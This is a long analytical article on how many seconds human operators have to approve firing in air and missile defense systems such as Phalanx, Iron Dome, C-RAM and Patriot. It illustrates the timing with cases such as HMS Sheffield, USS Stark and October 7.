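The Army is now connecting Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, which lets radars and launchers from different systems work together. IBCS reached initial operating capability in April 2023, and *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports a successful soldier-run flight test on October 2, 2025. Launching on a distant radar's track may give crews more time to decide, as it did for the cruiser's crew at Mountain Top.

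IBCS also automates more of the choice of weapon. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes an "any-sensor, best-weapon" approach that selects the most effective weapon for each threat and saves advanced interceptors for the hardest ones. IBCS then sends out targeting data for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", so both automatic firing and human approval remain possible.

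A company spokesperson told Army Technology at a demonstration in February 2025 that, in automatic mode, the system "is going to launch on its own, unless you deny it". The spokesperson called this "almost a semi autonomous mode", but it is automatic firing with a veto.

Staffing may push units toward automatic firing. Barone (2026) writes in *Lighter, more mobile* that the basic IBCS engagement center has two operators, that units often add a tent with ten more, and that future command posts will be smaller and more spread out. If fewer people at each post have to watch a picture assembled from many radars, approving every shot will become harder, even if missiles arrive no faster.

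Recent changes to Aegis affect what the crew sees and how quickly the software can be updated. Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin delivers first Integrated Combat System-enabled baseline to U.S. Navy* describes a May 2026 release with a rebuilt display component and software that is easier to update in pieces. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), Aegis now learns from each mission to tell real threats from false alarms, a process that used to take weeks or months. Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that the Navy sent improvements to deployed ships faster than ever before during the fighting.

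Better classification should leave fewer false tracks for a doctrine statement to act on. But an update can also change which objects meet a rule, even when the captain has not changed the rule itself. A crew that tested its doctrine on entering the region would then need to put the key back on red and test it again.

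## Sea-skimming missiles against ships

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the waves, and a ship can raise its radar only as high as its mast, so the ship detects the missile late. With the missile at 5 meters and the radar at 20, the horizon formula gives a little under 28 kilometers. Suppose the ship can accept an intercept 2 kilometers out and has the same interceptor and delays as in the cruise missile example. Against a subsonic missile flying at 300 meters per second, the crew has

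$$T = \frac{27{,}640 - 2{,}000}{300} - \frac{2{,}000}{700} - 10 - 3 \approx 70 \text{ seconds.}$$

Against a supersonic missile flying three times as fast, it has 13.

| Missile's speed | One shot | With a second shot in reserve | One shot, if the radar detects the missile only at 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 70 s | 54 s | 44 s |
| 900 m/s | 13 s | Impossible | 4 s |

Shoot-look-shoot doesn't work against the supersonic missile, whether a person or a machine decides to fire, because the first order to fire would have to come about two seconds before the radar detected the missile. A ship can take two shots only by firing both at once. The last column also shows how a destroyer could end up in the situation Montgomery imagines, with less than five seconds left.

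Thirteen seconds may be enough for an operator who is already watching the right part of the display to approve a shot, but not to consult anyone off the ship. Identification, which takes most of the time in other engagements, is easier here because no aircraft flies at 900 meters per second just above the sea. The track might still be false, but firing on it would probably waste an interceptor rather than kill a pilot. A subsonic missile is easier to confuse with a low-flying jet, but the crew has about a minute to check.

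*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text for U.S. Navy technicians, gives a similar window of less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it.

### Layers of defense

Ships use several types of interceptor. They fire long-range missiles such as the Standard Missile-2 first, if the radar detects the target early enough. Short-range missiles cover the last few kilometers. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the best intercept range of the Sea Sparrow, a common NATO ship missile, as 1.5 to 6.5 kilometers, with 6 to 25 seconds of flight. The smaller Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM) works best between 0.8 and 5 kilometers, with 3 to 10 seconds of flight. It homes in on the attacking missile's radio emissions and heat, without guidance from the ship.

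Automatic operation can begin before the last moment. The council describes Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic and "manned only to intervene", so the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Crews can also launch chaff, a cloud of reflective material that can draw a radar-guided missile away from the ship. Launching chaff at a false alarm wastes a few cartridges, so a crew can use it on suspicion, well before anyone would be willing to shoot. Most arguments for careful human approval therefore apply only weakly to decoys.

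On many U.S. ships without Aegis, software called the Ship Self-Defense System coordinates the missiles, guns and decoys. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a crew can have it recommend when to engage, or let it fire the weapons and launch the decoys automatically.

### How Phalanx decides to fire

The innermost layer is usually a fast-firing gun. The most common one on U.S. ships is Phalanx, a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun with its own radars. The Navy first installed it in 1980. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Dutch Goalkeeper, a 30-millimeter gun, works much the same way.

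Before an attack, the crew loads and calibrates the gun and chooses its mode from a panel near the mount or in the combat information center, the room from which the crew controls the ship's weapons. In stand-by mode, the gun won't fire. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and an operator fires it. In automatic mode, it fires by itself. Somebody also has to steer the ship so that its structure doesn't block the gun.

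From there, the automatic cycle runs as follows:

1. The search radar scans for objects and detects one.
2. The computer evaluates whether it is a threat. The program covers anti-ship missiles, and also fast aircraft at low altitude.
3. The tracking radar follows the target closely enough to aim the gun.
4. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim by comparing the two.
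5. The computer assesses whether the target is dead. If it is, the gun can move on to another.

An operator can break off an engagement with a manual override but has little time to use it. The National Research Council gives the gun a range of 5 kilometers down to 300 meters but rates its effectiveness as low beyond "a few kilometers" and inside half a kilometer. If the gun is effective from 2 kilometers down to half a kilometer, a subsonic missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds and a supersonic one in 1.7. The gun can fire about 375 rounds at the subsonic missile in that time, or 125 at the supersonic one. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), enough for about 20 seconds of fire.

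Manual mode can leave enough time to engage a slow missile. Suppose the "recommend fire" signal appears when the missile is 5 kilometers away, and the first bullets should meet it at 2 kilometers. The bullets leave the barrel at 1.1 kilometers per second, so they need at least 1.8 seconds to get there. That leaves the operator about 8 seconds to respond to a subsonic missile, which is tight but possible for somebody sitting at the panel. Against a supersonic missile the operator has 1.5 seconds, which a moment's hesitation would use up. If the computer recognizes the threat farther out, the operator has more time in both cases.

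A supersonic missile arrives so quickly that human approval is nearly impossible, but a single subsonic missile leaves time for it. Two subsonic missiles a few seconds apart might also make approval nearly impossible, because the operator would have to respond to the second while still watching the first.

Later versions of Phalanx can also shoot at small boats and at slow or hovering aircraft. The Navy added an infrared camera for these targets, and the National Research Council lists that arrangement as "man-in-the-loop". The same gun can therefore fire automatically at fast targets, while a person decides whether to fire at slow ones.

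A late hit may not save the ship. The council considers detonating the warhead the only effective way to stop a missile at short range, presumably because a damaged missile keeps most of its speed and may still reach the ship. Relying on the gun alone is therefore a poor way to gain time for a decision.

### HMS *Sheffield*, 1982

On May 4, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets approached a British task force. Each carried an Exocet, a French sea-skimming missile. The destroyer HMS *Sheffield* was one of three ships posted ahead of the aircraft carriers to guard against air attack. An Exocet hit her, and 20 of her crew died.

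In a written answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, a defense minister said that the carrier HMS *Invincible* detected a contact about 180 miles away, 13 minutes before *Sheffield* was hit. The contact was consistent with the Argentine aircraft, but the force had seen many spurious contacts over the previous days, and the carrier's crew judged this to be another. About six minutes before impact, the destroyer HMS *Glasgow* picked up the jets' radar transmissions and alerted the force. The minister concluded that *Sheffield* had five minutes' warning.

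*The Falklands War Part 9* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives a slightly different timetable. *Glasgow* picked up the first sweeps of the jets' radar at 13:56 GMT and reported two aircraft on her own radar at 14:00. The jets fired at 14:02, and the missile hit *Sheffield* about a minute later. *Sheffield* therefore had about seven minutes from the first sign of the jets and about three from the radar contact that confirmed it.

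*Glasgow* called her crew to action stations and fired chaff, but *Sheffield* did neither. Another minister explained in Hansard (1986) that *Sheffield*'s equipment for detecting enemy radars missed the signals because she was using a satellite transmitter that interfered with it. The interference explains why she didn't detect the radar sweeps herself, but not how she responded to *Glasgow*'s warning. The UK Defence Journal, summarizing the board of inquiry, reports that the anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom and his assistant had gone to the toilet. The officer on duty in the operations room failed to react, nobody called the captain, and officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" by the sight of the missiles.

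A faster decision to shoot probably would not have saved the ship. Her Sea Dart missiles were meant for targets at medium and high altitude, and her only close-range guns were two hand-operated 20-millimeter weapons. Naval Gazing very roughly guesses that Sea Dart might have had a 40 percent chance with the crew ready and the detection equipment on, and considers chaff more promising. The archive summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet*, a staff minute written about the attack, also lists weapons that destroy the missile as ineffective and stresses early warning.

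The crew therefore had minutes to launch chaff, which would have put nobody else at risk, but didn't launch it. An automatic gun would have helped because the crew, despite having enough time to act, wasn't ready. Britain bought the Phalanx automatic gun soon afterward.

It also put radar helicopters on its carriers. For a helicopter at 1,500 meters, the radar horizon against a missile at 5 meters is about 169 kilometers away. A subsonic missile covers that distance in nine minutes and a supersonic one in three. Unless the ship can fire using the helicopter's tracking data, as at Mountain Top, the crew can use the extra minutes only to prepare, for example by staffing its consoles and switching the gun to automatic.

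### USS *Stark*, 1987

Five years later, on the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocets at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The *Stark* had a Phalanx but didn't use it. The Navy's formal investigation, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute, and a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute analysis adds some of the distances.

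| Time before the first hit | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | *Stark*'s radar detects the fighter about 130 km away. |
| 6 minutes | An operator asks to radio a standard warning. The tactical action officer answers "No, wait". |
| 4 minutes | The fighter turns toward the ship, 60 km away. Nobody in the combat center notices. |
| 2 minutes | The fighter launches its first missile from 42 km. A lookout sees the light but takes it for something on the surface. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain, whom nobody can find. |
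| 1 minute | The fighter launches its second missile. The crew radios two warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the chaff launchers. |
| Under 1 minute | The lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report doesn't reach the tactical action officer. |

The investigators recorded times in whole minutes, so each entry could be off by most of a minute. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first.

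Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had left for the toilet about 20 minutes before the attack without telling the tactical action officer, and nobody had taken his place. The weapons control officer's seat was also empty at first, but when an ensign went to fill it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there. No one ordered any weapon to engage.

Lack of time to approve a shot doesn't explain this. Even counting from the launch of the first missile, the crew had about two minutes, and they could have used either manual or automatic mode. The rules of engagement also allowed a response. The force's orders stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

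The crew had correctly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi fighter but misjudged what it would do. The Naval Institute counts 330 such Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, and Iraqi aircraft flew over U.S. warships every day. Iraq was nearly an ally, so shooting down one of its planes over a misunderstanding was a serious worry. A year later, in the same waters, the crew of USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

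Three days before the attack, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. When it came within 39 miles, her crew asked the pilot for identification. While they waited, they turned the ship so that her weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned toward them. The incident shows that a crew could get ready to shoot without committing itself to shooting, though it doesn't prove that the preparations deterred the pilot.

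The argument for automatic mode is that Phalanx could have operated without the people who were missing or distracted. According to the Naval Institute, it might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic mode and turned the ship. The missiles came from near the edge of the gun's field of fire, possibly in its blind zone, so automatic mode without the turn might have done nothing.

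The crew also could not simply have left the automatic mode on for the whole deployment. The mode covers fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles, so the program could have misjudged any Iraqi jet that came close and fired on it. Switching the mode on only for the few minutes when a fighter was closing in would have reduced that risk, but this required an alert crew, which *Stark* lacked.

On both *Stark* and *Sheffield*, earlier false contacts had taught people to distrust warnings. *Stark* had equipment that could sound an alarm when it detected an incoming missile's radar, but the operator had turned off the sound because it went off too often and distracted him. Repeated false contacts wouldn't make an automatic gun less likely to respond to a real missile, but the gun might fire at the false contacts too.

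The first missile failed to explode, yet Navy investigators found that it did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. An interceptor or gun that disables a missile's warhead a few hundred meters away may therefore act too late to keep the fuel from hitting the ship.

### HMS *Gloucester* and USS *Gravely*

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward a group of ships that included the battleship USS *Missouri*. One fell into the sea. The destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, of the same class as *Sheffield*, shot down the other with Sea Dart. According to Naval Gazing, this is the only known use of Sea Dart against another missile.

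*Gloucester*'s crew had less than two minutes to respond to the Silkworm. The hard part was identifying it, because on radar it looked much like the American A-6 attack jets that had been flying home over the same water. An officer judged that it was a missile and ordered the shot in time. The Silkworm is subsonic and flies higher than an Exocet for much of its route, which made it an easier target for Sea Dart. The engagement is therefore good evidence that a prepared crew can approve a shot against a subsonic missile, but it doesn't show whether a crew could do so against a supersonic one flying at 5 meters.

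During the same attack, *Missouri* launched chaff, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at it. Some of the rounds hit the battleship. The Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes two seconds to react can't stop the first 150.

The clearest recent case of a missile reaching the innermost layer involved the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the U.S. military command for the Middle East, announced that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired one anti-ship cruise missile at about 11:30 p.m. on January 30, 2024, and that *Gravely* shot it down. A senior defense official confirmed to Navy Times that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship and that *Gravely* used Phalanx. At 300 meters per second, the missile would have covered that last nautical mile in about six seconds.

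The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* notes that officials had told CNN that U.S. destroyers usually intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more. That leaves around 45 seconds, enough for the ship to fire a short-range missile or the gun if the first interceptor misses.

*Gravely* is an Aegis ship with longer-range missiles, and the official wouldn't explain why they hadn't stopped this one. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile might have flown too low for the ship to detect early, or that the crew might have fired the ship's larger gun and missed. If the radar detected the missile late, that limited the time to respond, and the need for approval may have mattered little. An earlier miss would mean there had been time for at least one decision. The official accounts don't give the detection time or Phalanx's mode,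 so the incident doesn't prove that the ship survived only because Phalanx fired without human approval.

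## Rockets, shells and mortar bombs

On land, the shortest warnings come from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, which may travel only a few kilometers. Nothing steers an unguided rocket after its motor burns out or a shell after it leaves the barrel, so each follows an arc that no airliner could fly. This makes them easy to identify, as it does ballistic missiles, and is one reason some proposed rules on autonomous weapons would exempt systems that only intercept projectiles.

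The arc also shows where the projectile will land. Suppose the radar measures a rocket's height $y$, its horizontal speed $u$ and its upward speed $w$. Without air resistance, it will hit the ground after

$$t = \frac{w + \sqrt{w^2 + 2gy}}{g}$$

seconds, at a distance of $ut$ farther on. Take a rocket fired at 45 degrees toward a town 10 kilometers away. Five seconds after launch, an error of one meter per second in each of the two speeds moves the predicted impact point by up to about 80 meters. That is accurate enough to tell a town from the fields around it, though not one house from the next. More readings make the prediction better but use up time.

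### From flight time to seconds left

The attacker can shorten the flight by firing at a flatter angle. For a launch angle $\theta$, the earlier formula for flight time becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2R\tan\theta}{g}}$$

Suppose the radar detects the rocket 5 seconds after launch, when it has risen above the hills and buildings. The system needs another 5 seconds to build a track, predict the impact point and plan an intercept. Launching takes 1 second, the interceptor flies for 5, and it has to hit the rocket at least 5 seconds before it would land. These illustrative figures add up to 21 seconds, and the rest of the rocket's flight is the decision window.

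| Distance | Flight time at 45° | Window | Flight time at 30° | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 29 s | 8 s | 22 s | 1 s |
| 10 km | 45 s | 24 s | 34 s | 13 s |
| 20 km | 64 s | 43 s | 49 s | 28 s |
| 40 km | 90 s | 69 s | 69 s | 48 s |

A projectile fired on a flat trajectory from 4 kilometers away leaves no time for any real human approval. At 10 kilometers, an alert operator has time to look at the display and press a button, but not to consult headquarters.

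### How Iron Dome picks its targets

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a battery has a radar, a control center and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors.

According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, Iron Dome's computer plots each rocket's arc and marks in red the ones that threaten a protected area. For each of those, it works through more than 800 possible intercepts within a few seconds, accounting for no-fire zones and nearby friendly aircraft. It then presents the best plan for the operator's approval, and the battery fires as soon as the operator approves. The operator can also pick a different plan from the list or order a particular launcher to fire.

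Iron Dome filters out rockets headed for open ground before its computer proposes an interception. Tollast (2025), in *Israel's Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals*, quotes CSIS figures for a conflict in which armed groups in Gaza fired about 4,500 rockets. Iron Dome classed 800 of them as dangerous and shot down 735 of those, or 92 percent. Tollast dates the figures to 2021, but The Jerusalem Post gives 4,500 as the number for the 50-day war of 2014. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defense institute, credits much of the system's success to how quickly it sorts the dangerous rockets from the rest.

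The filter removes about four in five of the crew's decisions. A computer therefore leaves thousands of rockets alone, apparently without anyone approving each decision. People influence the result mainly by choosing the protected areas in advance. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defenses, explained in Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* (2017) that the military couldn't protect everything in a war with Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon. Cities and important sites would get priority over emptier areas.

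### Whether a person approves each launch

Accounts of the operator's role conflict. Raviv (2018) writes in *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* that "humans were also written out of the equation" to save time. By his account, there would be less than 15 seconds to decide how to respond to short-range fire from Gaza, so an automated system would decide. Five soldiers would monitor it from a trailer but would have no time to push a button.

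Officers who have done the job disagree. In February 2017, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov was commanding a shift near the resort of Eilat when four rockets came from Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. He told Ynetnews that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". The system also picks up birds, clouds, and rockets that the sides in Sinai fire at each other, so he had to judge whether these four threatened Israel. He asked a technician, who was getting slightly different data, what he was seeing, and decided to intercept, all within 14 seconds.

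An officer responsible for the Haifa area similarly says in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* that he approves the firing of interceptors, sometimes with only three to five seconds to consider everything. Israel Today also reports that a soldier always makes the final decision and pushes the firing switch.

The officers are better sources on how crews normally work, since Raviv was telling the story of the engineers who developed the system. Operators therefore usually seem to approve firing. Iron Dome may still have an automatic mode for the shortest flights. Kisilov's "auto-pilot" remark comes closest to denying this, but his example was Eilat, where he had 14 seconds. When a rocket leaves an officer three seconds, the two accounts may not differ much in practice, because the officer can do little except accept the computer's plan.

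Some other evidence fits either arrangement. A reporter for The Jerusalem Post who visited a battery in 2023 found that interceptors leave almost immediately and that soldiers near the launchers get no warning. But the control center is elsewhere, and an officer there could have approved the shot. While Iron Dome was still in development, Shai, a retired air defense colonel, wrote in the Hebrew article *The Active Defense Battle* that operators must be able to intervene in the system's decisions, but a veto would also meet that requirement. Block, in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, calls Iron Dome both "automated" and "human-in-the-loop", which is consistent if the computer does everything except release the shot.

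### Mistakes on an easy target

On the night of March 25, 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets from Gaza. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20, at roughly $50,000 each. Bullets, like rockets, follow a ballistic arc, and Haimovich said the track had behaved like a missile "in every way". The crew had five seconds, and he defended the battery commander's decision to fire.

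Human approval made no difference here because the commander relied on the same misleading track as the computer. The military's earlier decision to make the system more sensitive, which was made without a five-second limit, mattered more. The military had made that change because it expected demonstrations along the border. Haimovich told reporters that the air force is always balancing sensitivity against false alarms.

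Friendly aircraft are at risk too, even though they don't fly like rockets. During the fighting of May 2021, an Iron Dome interceptor headed for an Israeli F-15. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the crew on the ground noticed and ordered the interceptor to self-destruct seconds before it would have hit. The pilots learned of it only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* reports that a battery hit an Israeli Skylark drone in the same conflict.

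Iron Dome also has to shoot at drones, so its crews can't treat everything without a ballistic arc as harmless. The no-fire zones and protected airspace in its software evidently failed to protect the F-15, and a person was able to save it only because the Tamir can be stopped after launch.

### Guns that defend bases

The U.S. Army defends bases against the same weapons with C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a system that includes a land version of the automatic ship gun Phalanx. Commanders in Iraq made an urgent request in June 2004. The Pentagon test office's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* records that the warning equipment arrived in February 2005 and the gun reached one base that May. The office found the combination very effective in reducing casualties. CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025) shows the Army still training with the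 gun, firing it at Fort Bliss, Texas.

A mortar bomb fired from 4 kilometers away at 45 degrees is in the air for 29 seconds. Mortars often fire more steeply, and at 70 degrees the flight takes 47 seconds. Suppose detection and tracking take 10 seconds, and the first bullets take 2 seconds to reach the bomb and must get there 7 seconds before it lands. The crew then has about 10 seconds to decide if the bomb was fired at 45 degrees, and 28 seconds if it was fired at 70.

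The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes "a human operator certifying the target". A loudspeaker then warns soldiers of incoming fire, giving them a few seconds to take cover, and the gun fires. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes software that sounds the alarm once the sensors detect a threat, and does not mention an operator. Warning people before anyone has confirmed the target makes sense because a false alarm only makes them take cover briefly.

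A control post called the engagement operations cell makes the decision. Its crew is one officer, one noncommissioned officer and two junior soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training*. When the Army first borrowed the gun, it taught soldiers to run everything, but it later put sailors on the guns and kept soldiers in the cell, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*. Communication between the two groups has to work the first time because the window is only 10 seconds, and a trainer in Army Technology's *C-RAM system* names it as one of the hardest things to get right.

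The same gun can fire without approval at sea. A subsonic anti-ship missile and a mortar bomb can leave an operator a similar number of seconds, so the aircraft and people near the land version are a likelier reason for having a person certify its targets than flight time alone. Helicopters and transport planes use the airspace over a base, where people also live, and somebody in the cell has to know whether an aircraft is near the line of fire. The ship gun fires solid metal, but according to NavWeaps, the land version fires explosive rounds that self-destruct to reduce the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

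Germany bought two MANTIS systems to protect its bases in Afghanistan. The German military received them at the end of 2012 and later gave them to Slovakia. According to Janes, each system has six 35-millimeter guns, two radars and a command post. The guns fire airburst rounds, which explode near the target, so they don't have to hit it.

Army Technology calls MANTIS "fully automated", which could mean that it fires by itself, or only that it detects, tracks and aims by itself and then waits for a person to approve the shot. The command post doesn't show which is meant, because its crew could either approve shots or only veto them. The label is therefore weak evidence that Germany gave up human approval, especially since Iron Dome is described the same way.

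### October 7, 2023

Hamas opened its October 7 attack on Israel with the largest one-day rocket barrage the country had faced. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7* summarizes a Channel 12 report on an Israeli military inquiry. The inquiry found that Hamas fired 3,700 rockets in four hours, 1,400 of them in the first 20 minutes, and that Iron Dome did not intercept about half of them. The rockets killed 14 people.

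That half isn't comparable with the 92 percent of 2014, which counted only rockets that threatened something. Many of the rockets Iron Dome let through in 2023 may have been headed for open ground. But the inquiry also found that some batteries near Gaza stopped intercepting in the first minutes because of faults that the report didn't specify, and that many others ran out of interceptors.

A battery with four full launchers has 80 Tamirs (Tollast says about 20, which is the load of a single launcher). If it fires one every five seconds, it runs out in under seven minutes. Tollast describes resupply as the critical shortfall, because Hamas fighters had cut the roads and ambushed soldiers who were bringing more interceptors. An officer on the Gaza border told The Jerusalem Post that her team never ran out because a separate group kept resupplying it, and that many in that group were killed.

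Slow approval is not among the reported causes. Removing the approval step would have let crews fire sooner, but that would not have helped a battery that had run out of interceptors. The military's main lesson was to keep more batteries in place, even in quiet periods.

Another weakness of the method is that it depends on a predictable arc, which anti-tank missiles lack. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah sometimes got past the defenses with these missiles, which fly lower than rockets and on different paths. The Haifa officer said that other systems can handle them, and that rockets were still the main threat, followed by drones. Drones also lack a predictable arc, but they can leave more time for approval. When one came to gather intelligence, the officer called a superior and got permission before shooting it down.

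### What a laser changes

Iron Beam, a laser from Iron Dome's developer, Rafael, is meant to ease the shortage of interceptors. Greenberg (2026) reports in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* that it should destroy a target up to 10 kilometers away within four to five seconds of locking on, for a few dollars a shot.

A laser adds almost no time for a decision. In the rocket example, it saves the 6 seconds that the interceptor needs to launch and fly, but then has to stay on the target for 4 or 5 seconds, so the gain is only a second or two. However, an operator who notices a mistake could switch the beam off partway through, and firing in a false alarm like the one in 2018 would cost next to nothing.

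The laser has no missiles to run out of, but it can attack only one target at a time. At 4 to 5 seconds per rocket, it can attack at most 12 to 15 a minute, or 240 to 300 in 20 minutes, not counting the time it takes to swing between targets. If the same share of rockets was dangerous on October 7 as in 2014, about 250 of the first 1,400 needed stopping. One laser could barely have kept up even if those 250 had arrived evenly spaced and all within its range.

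As of late 2026, the laser has had little effect on Israel's defenses. The Defense Ministry declared it operational in September 2025, but Zomer (2026), in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*, reported in August that the military had received only one, couldn't yet use it and hadn't ordered more. In November, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* described strong progress in building others. The air force has said it needs 14 batteries for a significant effect. In tests announced at the end of June, crews ran the laser from Iron Dome's control center, so commanders could choose between a beam and a Tamir for each target. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources think it could take years for the laser to replace Iron Dome as the main short-range defense.

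## Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile flies a much longer and higher arc than the rockets from Gaza, but of the same kind. Infrared satellites can detect its exhaust within about a minute of launch, and distant radars pick up the missile soon afterward. Defenders therefore usually know about an attack for most of the flight, but the decision window is only part of that time.

The table shows this calculation for three missiles. The 40-minute flight time, from North Korea to Boston, comes from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a review of U.S. defenses against intercontinental missiles. The two shorter flight times are calculated, and the tracking and firing times are illustrative.

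| | 500 km, met by Patriot | 1,500 km, met by Arrow-3 or SM-3 | 11,000 km, met by Ground-based Midcourse Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 5 min 20 s | 10 min | 40 min |
| Time to impact when the track is ready | 39 s | 6 min | 32 min |
| Time to impact at the last useful order | 24 s | 2 min | 17 min |
| Decision window | 15 s | 4 min | 15 min |
| Who can authorize the shot | The crew, under rules set in advance | A regional commander, or a crew or ship's captain with delegated authority | U.S. Northern Command |

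The intercontinental missile is the fastest of the three, yet it leaves by far the most time for a decision.

### Patriot against short-range missiles

Patriot intercepts missiles close to the place it defends. In the example, its own radar detects the missile 100 kilometers away, 49 seconds before impact, and takes 10 seconds to build a track. The interceptor averages 1 kilometer a second and has to hit the missile at least 10 kilometers up. That leaves the crew 15 seconds to decide, out of a missile flight of more than five minutes. This is too short for a headquarters to take part, so a commander has to delegate the authority to fire beforehand.

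Other sensors can give the crew more time. Patriot can accept cues from the wider U.S. missile defense network, according to *Missile Defense System*, an annual review by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E). A cue lets the radar concentrate on a small patch of sky, where it can detect a missile farther out. If that doubles the detection distance to 200 kilometers, the crew has 72 seconds.

The lowest acceptable intercept height matters just as much. Suppose the missile scatters small bombs on its way down, so Patriot has to hit it at least 20 kilometers up. The crew then has 51 seconds to give the order to fire if it has a cue, but without one it would have to give the order 6 seconds before the track is ready.

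### Layers against medium-range missiles

The defense can try to intercept a medium-range missile more than once, at different altitudes. Israel's Arrow-3 and the U.S. Navy's ship-launched SM-3 hit their targets in space. THAAD intercepts lower, inside the atmosphere or just above it, and has a range of about 200 kilometers. Israel also has Arrow-2 and David's Sling for missiles that get past the outermost layer. Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* analyzes videos from June 2025 that show this sequence, with long-range interceptors meeting Iranian missiles over Jordan and shorter-range ones engaging whatever arrives afterward.

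The example in the table assumes that distant radars have a track four minutes after launch and that the intercept takes place at least 100 kilometers up. Crews can't spend all of the remaining four minutes on approval. Ralph Savelsberg, a missile defense specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, explains in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) that the defense also has to work out which object is the warhead after it separates from its booster. Arrow-3 and SM-3 carry infrared sensors for this, but they succeed more often if the radars have already narrowed down the choice. The sorting takes longer when there are more objects in the sky.

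A lower layer makes shoot-look-shoot possible. A THAAD interceptor averaging 2 kilometers a second, with a lowest intercept height of 40 kilometers, can launch as late as 51 seconds before impact. To allow 10 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit before firing THAAD, the first order must go out about 40 seconds earlier. The person giving that order still has about three minutes to decide.

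That assumes the two crews share what they know, but they may belong to different services or different countries. DOT&E lists coordinating engagements among the five biggest challenges for U.S. missile defense.

### Ten soldiers and an intercontinental missile

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) protects the United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four in California, according to Sankaran and Fetter. According to the American Physical Society, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes. GMD has to hit the warhead while it coasts. Its final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute.

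Two crews of five soldiers are on duty at all times, one in Alaska and one in Colorado. Their commanders described the work in Breaking Defense's *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles* (2022). Some crew members monitor the sensor data and suggest courses of action. A director and a deputy assess the situation and talk to the officer who can release the weapons, and others launch the interceptors. Each crew spends the first four or five hours of a 12-hour shift on simulated attacks, and can switch to a real one within seconds. Sheely's *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test* (2021) calls the soldiers who launched a test interceptor "the necessary human-in-the-loop".

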